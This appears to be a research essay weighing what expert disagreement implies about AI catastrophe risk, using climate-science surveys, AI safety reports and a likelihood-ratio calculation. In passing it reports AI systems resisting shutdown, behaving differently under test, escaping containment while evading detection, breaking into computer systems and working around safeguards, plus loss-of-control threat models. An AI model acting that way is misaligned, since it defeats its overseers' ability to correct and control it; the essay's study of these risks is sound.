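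Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI thirteen years sooner, yet fewer gave a high chance of disaster. Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute also suggest that people who expect faster AI progress do not always see a higher risk. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, even though superforecasters had given much lower odds of extinction than AI experts in 2022.

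The institute questions its panel repeatedly, which should make real changes of mind easier to detect. But the first three rounds, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covered the pace of progress, AI in science, and adoption and social effects, not the risk of extinction. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, and the results would be the closest match to the 2023 baseline, but in October 2025 it still described them as "coming soon". The UCL, Field and Delphi surveys cannot substitute for those results because none of them asked the same question.

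There are stronger signs of a change in what researchers want done. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of participants preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster.

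This comparison is only suggestive. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an answer. Differences in who took part could also explain some of the gap. Even a real shift would not mean researchers now think extinction is more likely, since someone who has always put the risk at 5% may favour a slowdown once the technology seems close.

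## Were climate scientists once as divided as AI researchers are now?

Around 1990, climate scientists disagreed about future warming roughly as much as AI researchers now disagree about catastrophe. But nearly all climate scientists already accepted the theory behind the warnings about climate change, and most surveys of them covered outcomes far milder than human extinction. Over the next two decades, their agreement grew quickly on the cause of warming but much more slowly on how bad it would get.

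### The early polls

In the mid-1970s the National Defense University (NDU), which belongs to the US Defense Department, polled experts about the climate of the year 2000. Officials were worried about food supplies and could not wait for scientists to settle whether the world was warming or cooling. NDU chose a panel with diverse views and sent each member a graph of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere. Members extended the graph with three lines: a middle path, a low path with a 10% chance that temperatures would fall below it, and a high path with a 10% chance that they would rise above it. Nineteen people answered, and NDU sorted them by their forecasts:

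| Expected change by 2000 | Experts |
|---|---|
| Cooling of 0.3 to 1.2°C | 1 |
| Cooling of 0.05 to 0.3°C | 3 |
| Between 0.05°C cooler and 0.25°C warmer | 10 |
| Warming of 0.25 to 0.6°C | 4 |
| Warming of 0.6 to 1.8°C | 1 |

NDU then averaged the forecasts and reported that catastrophic climate change by 2000 was unlikely. Stewart and Glantz objected in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985) that averaging people who expect cooling with people who expect warming "gives the impression of consensus where none exists". They also pointed out that the printed graph covered only 1°C, which may have discouraged extreme answers. Because NDU had picked the panel for its diversity, the counts cannot show how the whole field was divided.

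By 1990 very few scientists expected cooling. That year a newsletter, *Global Environmental Change Report*, polled 331 scientists in 41 countries. *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* (Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione, 1992) reports that 96% accepted that adding greenhouse gases to the air would warm the climate. But 19% of the scientists put the probability of at least 2°C of greenhouse warming in the next hundred years above 90%, while 9% put it below 10%.

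In 1991 the polling company Gallup telephoned 400 members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union. Their estimates of the probability that humans would cause at least 2°C of warming within 50 to 100 years ranged from 0 to 100%. About 22% put the probability at 70% or higher, 26% put it below 30%, and 16% did not know. Nine in ten described the study of climate change as an "emerging" science rather than a fairly mature one.

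The radio host Rush Limbaugh later wrote that, according to this poll, 53% of scientists did not believe in global warming and only 17% did. According to a page that scr4 (2004) quoted on the Straight Dope message board, Gallup issued a written correction, and the real figures were 66% who agreed that warming had occurred and 10% who disagreed. People who quote the poll accurately can still choose very different numbers, since only 60% said that average temperatures had risen over the past century and only 41% thought the evidence substantiated human-caused warming.

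Scientists who had worked on the IPCC's first report were also divided. In 1991 Fred Singer and a colleague sent a questionnaire to 102 of its contributors and reviewers, and about a third replied. Their estimates of how much of the past century's warming was due to the greenhouse effect ranged from 0 to 100%. Most respondents agreed with the report's statement that the available measurements could not show that greenhouse gases had caused a large part of the warming.

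Stewart and colleagues carried out a survey of their own through an electronic bulletin board for ocean and atmospheric scientists. They quoted the IPCC's forecast that the world would warm by 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade if emissions continued to grow, and asked how likely it was to be right. The 118 participants gave it a 59% chance on average. Most of them fell into three groups:

- 13 sceptics gave the forecast a 22% chance on average and expected almost no warming.
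- 39 people emphasised the uncertainty and gave it a 55% chance.
- 37 people gave it an 85% chance and expected about as much warming as the IPCC did.

The participants had volunteered, so the size of each group is weak evidence of how common each view was in the field. But all 13 sceptics said that much of their research concerned climate change, so the survey does show that some active researchers doubted the forecast. In later surveys, by contrast, climate specialists agreed more than other scientists did.

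### An early survey about a climate catastrophe

Around the end of 1991, the environmental group Greenpeace polled scientists about an extreme outcome. It wrote to 400 who had worked on the IPCC report or recently published relevant papers in *Science* or *Nature*, and asked whether there would be a point of no return at which continuing with existing policies would "run a serious risk of instigating a runaway greenhouse effect". Of the 113 who replied, 13% said probably, 32% possibly and 47% probably not.

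Greenpeace added the first two groups and announced that almost half of climate scientists thought a runaway effect was possible. Five years later *Chicken Littles Running Scared*, an opinion article in The Spokesman-Review, used the same survey to argue that "only 13 percent" expected one. Neither summary matches the question, which was about a serious risk of runaway warming. A scientist who put the chance of runaway warming at one in ten could have answered "probably". The question also didn't define "runaway", which can mean anything from warming that reinforces itself to a process that would boil the oceans.

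Stewart and colleagues criticised a Greenpeace scientist for saying that the result revealed a growing fear of "complete ecological collapse". The survey had not mentioned ecological collapse, and a single survey cannot show that a belief is growing.

Other researchers sought more careful answers through expert elicitation, usually in long interviews. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines this as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" about an uncertain quantity, often in the form of probabilities. In 1995, Morgan and David Keith used the method to question climate scientists about several quantities, including climate sensitivity. A US government draft, CCSP (2008), notes that people questioned separately can give extreme views they might not share in a group.

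Even careful interviewers assume that the expert has a probability to give. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, by Millner, Calel and colleagues, examines whether this is true of climate scientists. The same doubt applies more strongly to AI surveys, in which thousands of people fill in a form about an event that their research doesn't measure directly.

### How agreement on the cause grew

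The best evidence of change comes from a survey that repeated several of Gallup's questions word for word. In 2007 the Statistical Assessment Service at George Mason University had a polling company question 489 members of the same two American societies by post. Lichter (2008), in *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers*, compares the answers:

| | 1991 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average global temperatures have risen | 60% | 97% |
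| The evidence substantiates human-caused warming | 41% | 74% |
| There is at least an even chance of 2°C of warming in the next 50 to 100 years | 47% | 56% |

The first two increases are far too large to be chance, though some of the change may come from surveying by post instead of telephone. Lichter also writes that belief in human-caused warming had "more than doubled", but this appears to compare answers to two different questions: 41% in 1991 thought the evidence was sufficient, and 84% in 2007 personally believed humans were causing warming. On the question asked in both years, the share rose by about four-fifths.

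The share who expected at least 2°C of further warming (third row) rose by 9 percentage points in sixteen years, while the share who thought the evidence showed human-caused warming rose by 33. Scientists could use a longer temperature record and better models to check whether the world had already warmed. Future warming also depends on how much people emit, which scientists cannot learn by measuring the climate.

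Dennis Bray, a sociologist, and Hans von Storch, a climate scientist, ran a longer series of surveys from Germany, questioning climate researchers from many countries five times between 1996 and 2015 (von Storch and Gualdi, *What do climate scholars think about climate science*). For the 2008 survey, they emailed 2,059 people, and 18% replied (Bray and von Storch 2010, *CliSci2008*). On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents were very convinced that the climate was changing (an average of 6.4) and fairly convinced that humans were causing most of the change (5.7).

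The participants had much less faith in some parts of climate models. They rated the models' treatment of clouds at 2.7 and their ability to predict extreme events over the next fifty years at 2.3. A scientist can doubt those predictions and still be convinced that humans are warming the planet, because the evidence for that does not depend on predicting individual storms.

Both sides of the public debate have argued over these surveys. *Bray and von Storch on Tollefson's piece* (Bray and von Storch, 2011) confirmed a journalist's report that more than 85% of participants in the 2008 survey agreed that human activity was behind climate change. The journalist also reported that Joseph Bast, founder of the Heartland Institute, which opposes action on climate change, dismissed this finding. In 2014 Bast and a co-author called Bray and von Storch's surveys "rigorous" in a Wall Street Journal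 article disputing the 97% consensus. *Misrepresentation of Bray and von Storch survey* (Bray, 2014) objected to how Bast and his co-author had used the results.

### Economists and natural scientists on the damage

Surveys about AI catastrophe are closer to surveys about how much harm warming would do than to surveys about what causes it. The economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts about that harm, and in *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994) he called the range of their estimates "enormous".

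He asked them to assume a given amount of warming and estimate the resulting loss of world output, including harm that has no market price. They gave a middle estimate, along with a low and a high one that each had a 10% chance of being exceeded in its direction. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, list the answers of the 18 people who completed this part. The average middle estimates were:

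| Group | Loss from 3°C by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mainly economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Everyone | 3.6% | 10.4% |

In the survey, natural scientists expected on average about ten times as much damage as mainstream economists. But the natural scientists' averages match the answers of just two people, one of whom expected a loss of 62% from 6°C of warming and the other 15%. The environmental economists' averages match the answers of three people, one of whom expected 30%. The survey shows that well-informed people could disagree widely about the damage, but it is weak evidence of how natural scientists in general differed from economists.

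The disagreement was partly about what to count. People who expected heavy losses tended to think that more of them would fall outside the market economy, on things such as species and ecosystems. The disagreement was also partly about abrupt changes in the climate, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that economists' damage estimates typically assume no such tipping point before 2100, although scientists had warned in a review that several could occur within the century.

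The range of experts' answers can matter more than their average. In Nordhaus's economic model, the optimal carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 a ton. Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model repeatedly with damage estimates drawn from across the experts' range. The average optimal tax rose to $40, and in the most pessimistic 5% of runs it was at least $193. Rare, very severe outcomes accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, and the experts' higher average estimates accounted for the rest.

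Economists later became more worried. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. They predicted that one warming scenario would reduce world output by roughly 10%, far more than economists had predicted in older surveys (Sustainable Brands, *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*). In a larger survey, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) found wide agreement among 738 economists that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably outweigh the costs.

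### Do climate experts agree about catastrophe?

Climate scientists agreed much less about the danger than about the cause. In the 2007 American survey, 41% thought climate change would pose a very great danger to the Earth within 50 to 100 years, 44% expected moderate danger, and 13% relatively little. In the same survey, 97% agreed that the world had warmed.

In Bray and von Storch's 2008 survey, climate scientists rated the potential for catastrophe in other parts of the world within fifty years, if nobody did anything about climate change, at an average of 5.7 out of 7. Human causation received the same average score. They were less worried about their own countries (4.6) and about the next ten years (4.3 for other parts of the world). In a loose sense, many of them expected catastrophe. But "catastrophe" could mean a drought that kills many thousands of people, and "potential" could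 mean anything from a small chance to near certainty. The survey had no question about human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

Bray reported in a 2010 article that taking part in the IPCC made little difference to scientists' views in most cases. He also noticed that critics had once mainly accused the panel of exaggerating, but a newer group, including many people who had worked on its reports, thought it underestimated some effects. Scientists were increasingly disagreeing about how severe climate change would be rather than whether humans were causing it.

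### Comparing similar questions

When AI researchers' answers are set beside those of climate scientists on the same kind of question, the two fields look alike in some ways and very different in others:

| Kind of claim | Climate experts | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | 96% accepted the greenhouse principle (1990) | Just over half agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (Field's survey, 2025) |
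| The process is under way | 41% thought the evidence substantiated human-caused warming (1991) | No equivalent question |
| An extreme outcome is possible | 4 of 18 gave at least a 10% chance of losing a quarter of world output, given 6°C of warming (1994) | 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, given machines that surpass people at every task (2023) |

The last row is the closest comparison, because both surveys asked people to assume a large change and then judge its consequences. In both, a substantial minority considered a disaster reasonably likely, while most thought it improbable. But the disasters differ greatly in size. The AI question gave human extinction as its example of a disaster, whereas if world output had tripled by 2090, losing a quarter of it would still leave more than twice as much as in 1994.

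The comparison of mechanisms is less exact, because Field's participants were judging how future machines would behave, but it shows the clearest difference between the two disciplines. Physicists could measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and climate scientists mostly argued about how strongly the planet would respond. AI researchers still disagree about whether the systems they expect to build would have the dangerous tendencies at all.

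Defenders of AI warnings are therefore right that experts can be deeply divided about a real hazard. But the claim climate scientists came to agree on was much milder than a prediction of global catastrophe.

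## Has any official scientific assessment judged the risk of AI catastrophe?

No official scientific assessment has estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The two closest equivalents to the IPCC's reports both discuss the danger that people will lose control of AI. The International AI Safety Report notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. A United Nations panel warned in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking, but it gave no probability that control will fail.

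### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates in late 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the first update was necessary because the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report.

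*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then goes to advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

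Governments have little control over the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their nominees provide "technical feedback only". The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) says the British government agreed that the writers should be completely independent, although Britain's AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat. Thirty countries nominated advisers for that edition, including the United States, which sent a Commerce Department official. The 2026 edition lists the same countries except the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

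The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government. Contributors to the 2026 edition disagree about the danger. They include Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who have both warned about it. They also include Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, and Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. This mix makes a one-sided report less likely, but it does not mean that the contributors agreed.

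Each edition records disagreement. The 2024 interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, noted that experts "have different views" on whether humanity could lose control of AI with catastrophic results. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

The 2026 edition is more specific about how people might lose control of AI. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, this could happen if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities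 for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

That judgment dates from February 2026, five months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, said that AI agents had escaped containment while trying to avoid detection, and called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat". These incidents are evidence about one of the three abilities, evading oversight, but they fall far short of a permanent loss of human control. Bengio was also speaking for himself, not for the experts whose work he chairs.

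### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States and China. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

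The panel first met in March and released a preliminary report on July 1. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, but does not mention any outside review of the preliminary text. It plans to consult external experts more widely from now on.

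In a written disclaimer, members affirm their "broad" agreement with the findings, but they are not expected to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. The disclaimer is a better guide to what the members accepted.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role in choosing people | Nominate authors, whom a bureau selects | Nominate advisers, who do not write the text | Appoint members whom the Secretary-General proposes |
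| Review | Three rounds of comments, which the IPCC publishes | Outside specialists, then advisers, companies and civil society | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report |
| Government approval | Every line of the summary | None | None |
| Who endorses the findings | Member governments, for the summary | Nobody in particular | Members, broadly but not point by point |

A government that approves an IPCC summary is committed to it, but no government is committed to either AI report in that way. However, this also leaves delegations unable to delay a sentence about AI, the way Saudi Arabia and Kuwait delayed sentences in the climate summary in 1995.

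The UN panel also makes no policy recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to test new AI models, Bengio replied that recommendations would make its work "very politicized". The US Surgeon General's committee on smoking likewise judged only the hazard.

The two AI reports are not independent of each other. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites the 2026 edition repeatedly. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups of experts would be.

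### What the panel found about losing control

The UN panel is most concerned about AI agents, which plan and act with little human supervision. It concludes that the risk of losing control of one or more agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. It has several reasons:

- In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
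- Some models can recognise when researchers are testing them and may behave differently, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety.
- Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which could produce systems that outsmart the people trying to control them.
- Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped".

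The last claim needs better support. The panel cites only a 2015 paper for it, whose authors include Soares and Yudkowsky, and a paper from 2015 cannot show what methods exist in 2026. The claim may still be correct, and elsewhere the panel describes specific weaknesses in current tests.

The General Assembly asked the panel to record scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the panel does this much better for economics than for loss of control. It reports that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten and explains which assumptions produce the difference, but it gives no comparable range of opinion on whether people will lose control of AI. Loss of control is also missing from the seven subjects on which the panel says it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The panel lists those subjects only as examples, so the omission does not mean that it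 considers the question settled.

Bengio acknowledged the division more directly at a public session in February 2026, saying that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, "don't always agree on what to expect for the future" (Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026)). He compared AI to climate tipping points, which scientists have too little past evidence to predict with certainty but which could be severe enough to deserve attention anyway.

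### A missing guarantee is not a forecast

The panel writes that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," and Bengio says in the press release that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both statements describe what researchers cannot show. They would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand or nine in ten, so neither is an estimate of how likely it is.

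The finding that the risk is growing also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. A risk can grow a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and still be small.

When nobody has ruled out a danger, how much people should worry about it depends partly on how far researchers have narrowed its possible size or likelihood. The Danish studies of MMR ruled out all but a very small effect on autism, and the IPCC judged the collapse of ice sheets less likely than its main projections. The UN panel neither sets an upper limit on the risk of AI catastrophe nor compares it with more probable outcomes.

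The panel also uses the word "catastrophic" loosely. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and its first example is inexperienced people using AI for purposes such as fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology. The preliminary report does not mention human extinction, so a member could agree with the warning and still think extinction very unlikely.

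### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early also has drawbacks, because governments may entrench measures that do not work.

Evidence on asbestos came slowly because the cancers took decades to appear, whereas AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. The 2025 edition was finished on December 5, 2024. Before it was published the following month, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far higher than any earlier model on several difficult tests. One was a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio added a note saying that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written.

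The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identifies other obstacles to gathering evidence. AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose which results to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests during training, which makes their scores misleading. Many tests have also become so easy that a very capable model and a better one both score almost perfectly.

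The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes ways to reduce the delay. Researchers can keep their test questions private and replace fixed quizzes with realistic tasks. They can examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, though for many commercial models they would need much more access than companies now allow. Governments and companies can also collect reports of problems after a model's release, as regulators do in other high-risk industries.

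The dilemma is a reason to gather evidence sooner and to consider acting before the evidence is complete. It does not make catastrophe more likely, and American officials could have described the 1976 swine flu alarm as the same dilemma.

### What signatures can show

Public warnings can go further than assessments because the people who sign them do not have to describe all the evidence or satisfy colleagues who disagree. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement of 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It disproved the common claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, though signatures from a few eminent researchers would have been enough to do that.

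The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 saw "a real risk" that AI would soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, as companies come close to automating AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. Their concern is more informative because they know about unreleased systems that outside researchers cannot examine. But they work for competing companies, and a coordinated slowdown would affect those companies' business.

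The two statements cannot show that concern has grown since 2023, because they make different claims and only employees of leading AI companies could sign the second. They also cannot show what share of people hold these views, since 1,171 signatures would be 23% of 5,000 eligible employees but only about 2% of 50,000.

Some signatories added comments, and their reasons differ. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for the request, but not of a shared estimate of the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly to make more people aware of a "possible need" for coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google began with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity" and argued for introducing it carefully.

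In September 2026, Hinton and other prominent researchers published a white paper that gave more of their reasoning. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the other authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The group estimates that once AI can do research as well as human experts, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes only weeks.

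The paper calls for independent evaluators, mandatory reporting of incidents and ways to pause some AI work. It also says an intelligence explosion is far from certain, because limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. Other researchers can test those possibilities, which makes the paper more useful as evidence than a longer list of names would be.

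## Does the lack of agreement count against claims of AI catastrophe?

The lack of agreement is strong evidence against claims of AI catastrophe if the warnings began in 1965, but very weak evidence if they began in 2023. It is also a better argument against some policies than against the claims themselves, because a government may owe an explanation to people who doubt a danger, even if the danger later turns out to be real.

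### No theory and no trend

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction from AI. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these reveal nothing about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
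- **A reliable model.** Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can work out how often a very large one should occur. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.
- **Personal judgement.** In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They had spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

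On this view, experts disagree because they lack the evidence to settle the matter. Doctors in 1950 could count deaths from lung cancer, and chemists in 1976 could measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone. People who warn of AI catastrophe have no accepted theory of how the predicted harm would come about and no measured trend towards it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect people to stay in control. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. Similarly, they expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners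 would shut it down and redesign it.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by AI systems an important engineering problem that developers can tackle partly with the help of other AI. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk because it depends on uncertain assumptions that research could help test.

Their conclusion is mainly about what governments may do. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but ask for stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm. This principle could be correct even if the danger is real. In 1925, a government would have struggled to justify a ban on leaded petrol to a reasonable doubter, even though the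 petrol was poisoning people.

### Slow standards and a fast technology

Cotra, who also prefers to base policy on established science, accepts that claims about superintelligence are speculative. But she points out that Arrhenius's claims about carbon dioxide were speculative too, and she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger. She writes that science's cautious standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it.

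Cotra also thinks the field has learned a lot already. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies now do all three. There are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. She doubts that the evidence on AI will ever be as solid as the evidence on tobacco or greenhouse gases, but she thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late.

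Events have mostly settled questions about what people would do with AI. The answers show that some safeguards people once took for granted are missing, but not that an AI system would take control if it could. Experts can also disagree early on about a warning that turns out to be false. In 1971 climate scientists disagreed about whether the world would cool or warm, and those who expected cooling were wrong. If AI research is at an early stage, disagreement is weak evidence against the warning of catastrophe, but being at an early stage is not evidence for the warning.

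### Can experts agree about something that has never happened?

Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to reach a consensus about AI risks because the two sides' differences in worldview are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". If they are right, researchers would probably disagree whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the disagreement would be weak evidence either way.

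Asteroids show that experts can agree about a catastrophe nobody has witnessed, as long as they can test the steps that lead to it. Chemists accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone before anyone had observed a loss. Nuclear winter remains disputed largely because nobody can test the step from burning cities to soot in the stratosphere.

Researchers can test for some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe, such as AI systems hiding what they are doing, resisting shutdown or getting around security controls. It is much harder to test whether a system that did all of this could defeat every attempt to stop it.

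Experts may also have different events in mind. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety charity. His working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their own successors. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

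Conitzer, a computer scientist who specialises in game theory, concluded that the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, which would still work mostly through computers. Others pictured AI that runs its own factories and robots, or AI whose reasoning no human could follow. He is not sure anyone has thought much about which is most likely. Two researchers who give different probabilities of catastrophe may therefore agree on how likely each outcome is to lead to catastrophe, and differ only in which outcome they have considered.

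### A calculation with three starting dates

The six real hazards compared earlier give a rough idea of how much the disagreement about AI should count. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is the share of the six that still lacked official acceptance after the same number of years. The denominator is the share of false alarms that lack it, which is 95% if we assume that official reviewers endorse 5% of false alarms.

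Three dates could count as the start of the AI warnings. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that this would leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how such a machine might escape control. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

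Sixty-one years have passed since 1965. One of the six real hazards still lacked acceptance 61 years after the earliest published warning about it, so the ratio is 1/6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.18. Someone who would otherwise give the AI warning a 10% chance of being right starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 0.18 gives about 1 to 51, or a 2% chance.

The table repeats the calculation for each date. It also shows the result if we count from the first evidence that official reviewers would have found hard to dismiss, which shortens the historical lags.

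| AI warnings began | Years so far | Ratio, counting from earliest warning | A 10% chance becomes | Ratio, counting from first strong evidence | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 61 | 0.18 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 2014 | 12 | 1.05 | 10.5% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.05 | 10.5% | 0.88 | 9% |

The 0% in the top row is not a serious result, because Good had no strong evidence in 1965, since no machine existed to test the idea on. The ratios of 1.05 are not serious evidence for the warning either. They appear because none of the six hazards gained acceptance within twelve years of the earliest warning, and in a larger sample a few probably would have.

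The table also leaves out real hazards that experts never accept. If these make up a quarter of all real hazards, the ratio for 1965 rises from 0.18 to 0.39, and a 10% chance falls to 4% instead of 2%. The six claims also concern harms far milder than human extinction. If experts take longer to agree about extreme claims, every ratio moves closer to 1. But if AI research produces evidence as quickly as Cotra hopes, a few years of disagreement should count more against a claim than they did with asbestos.

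The later dates are easier to defend than 1965, and if we use either one, disagreement cuts the odds that the warning is right by at most about half.

### Divided or rejected?

The calculation treats every warning without agreement alike, although experts may be divided about one and have rejected another. Invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that ten years after the first warnings, 100 real hazards and 100 false alarms stand as follows:

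| Expert opinion | Real hazards | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Divided | 60 | 45 | 1.33 |
| Rejected | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

Combining the bottom two rows gives a ratio of 70 ÷ 95, or 0.74, so a lack of agreement counts slightly against a warning. But divided opinion counts slightly in favour in this example, because experts have already rejected half of the false alarms. Nobody has collected the real figures. The general point holds whenever experts reject false alarms faster than real hazards, as they did with the MMR claim, which an official review found against within six years. Experts can also reject a real hazard, as when an American committee found no good grounds to ban leaded petrol, four years after the first warning about it.

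Whether researchers are divided about AI catastrophe depends on the claim. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least half of the participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or less, even assuming machines that surpass people at every task. Most therefore reject the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But 38% put the chance at 10% or more, so researchers are divided about the weaker claim that there is a serious risk, which no official assessment has rejected.

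### Would a 5% risk justify action without a consensus?

If the typical AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance, governments may not need to wait for experts to agree that it will happen. A 5% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

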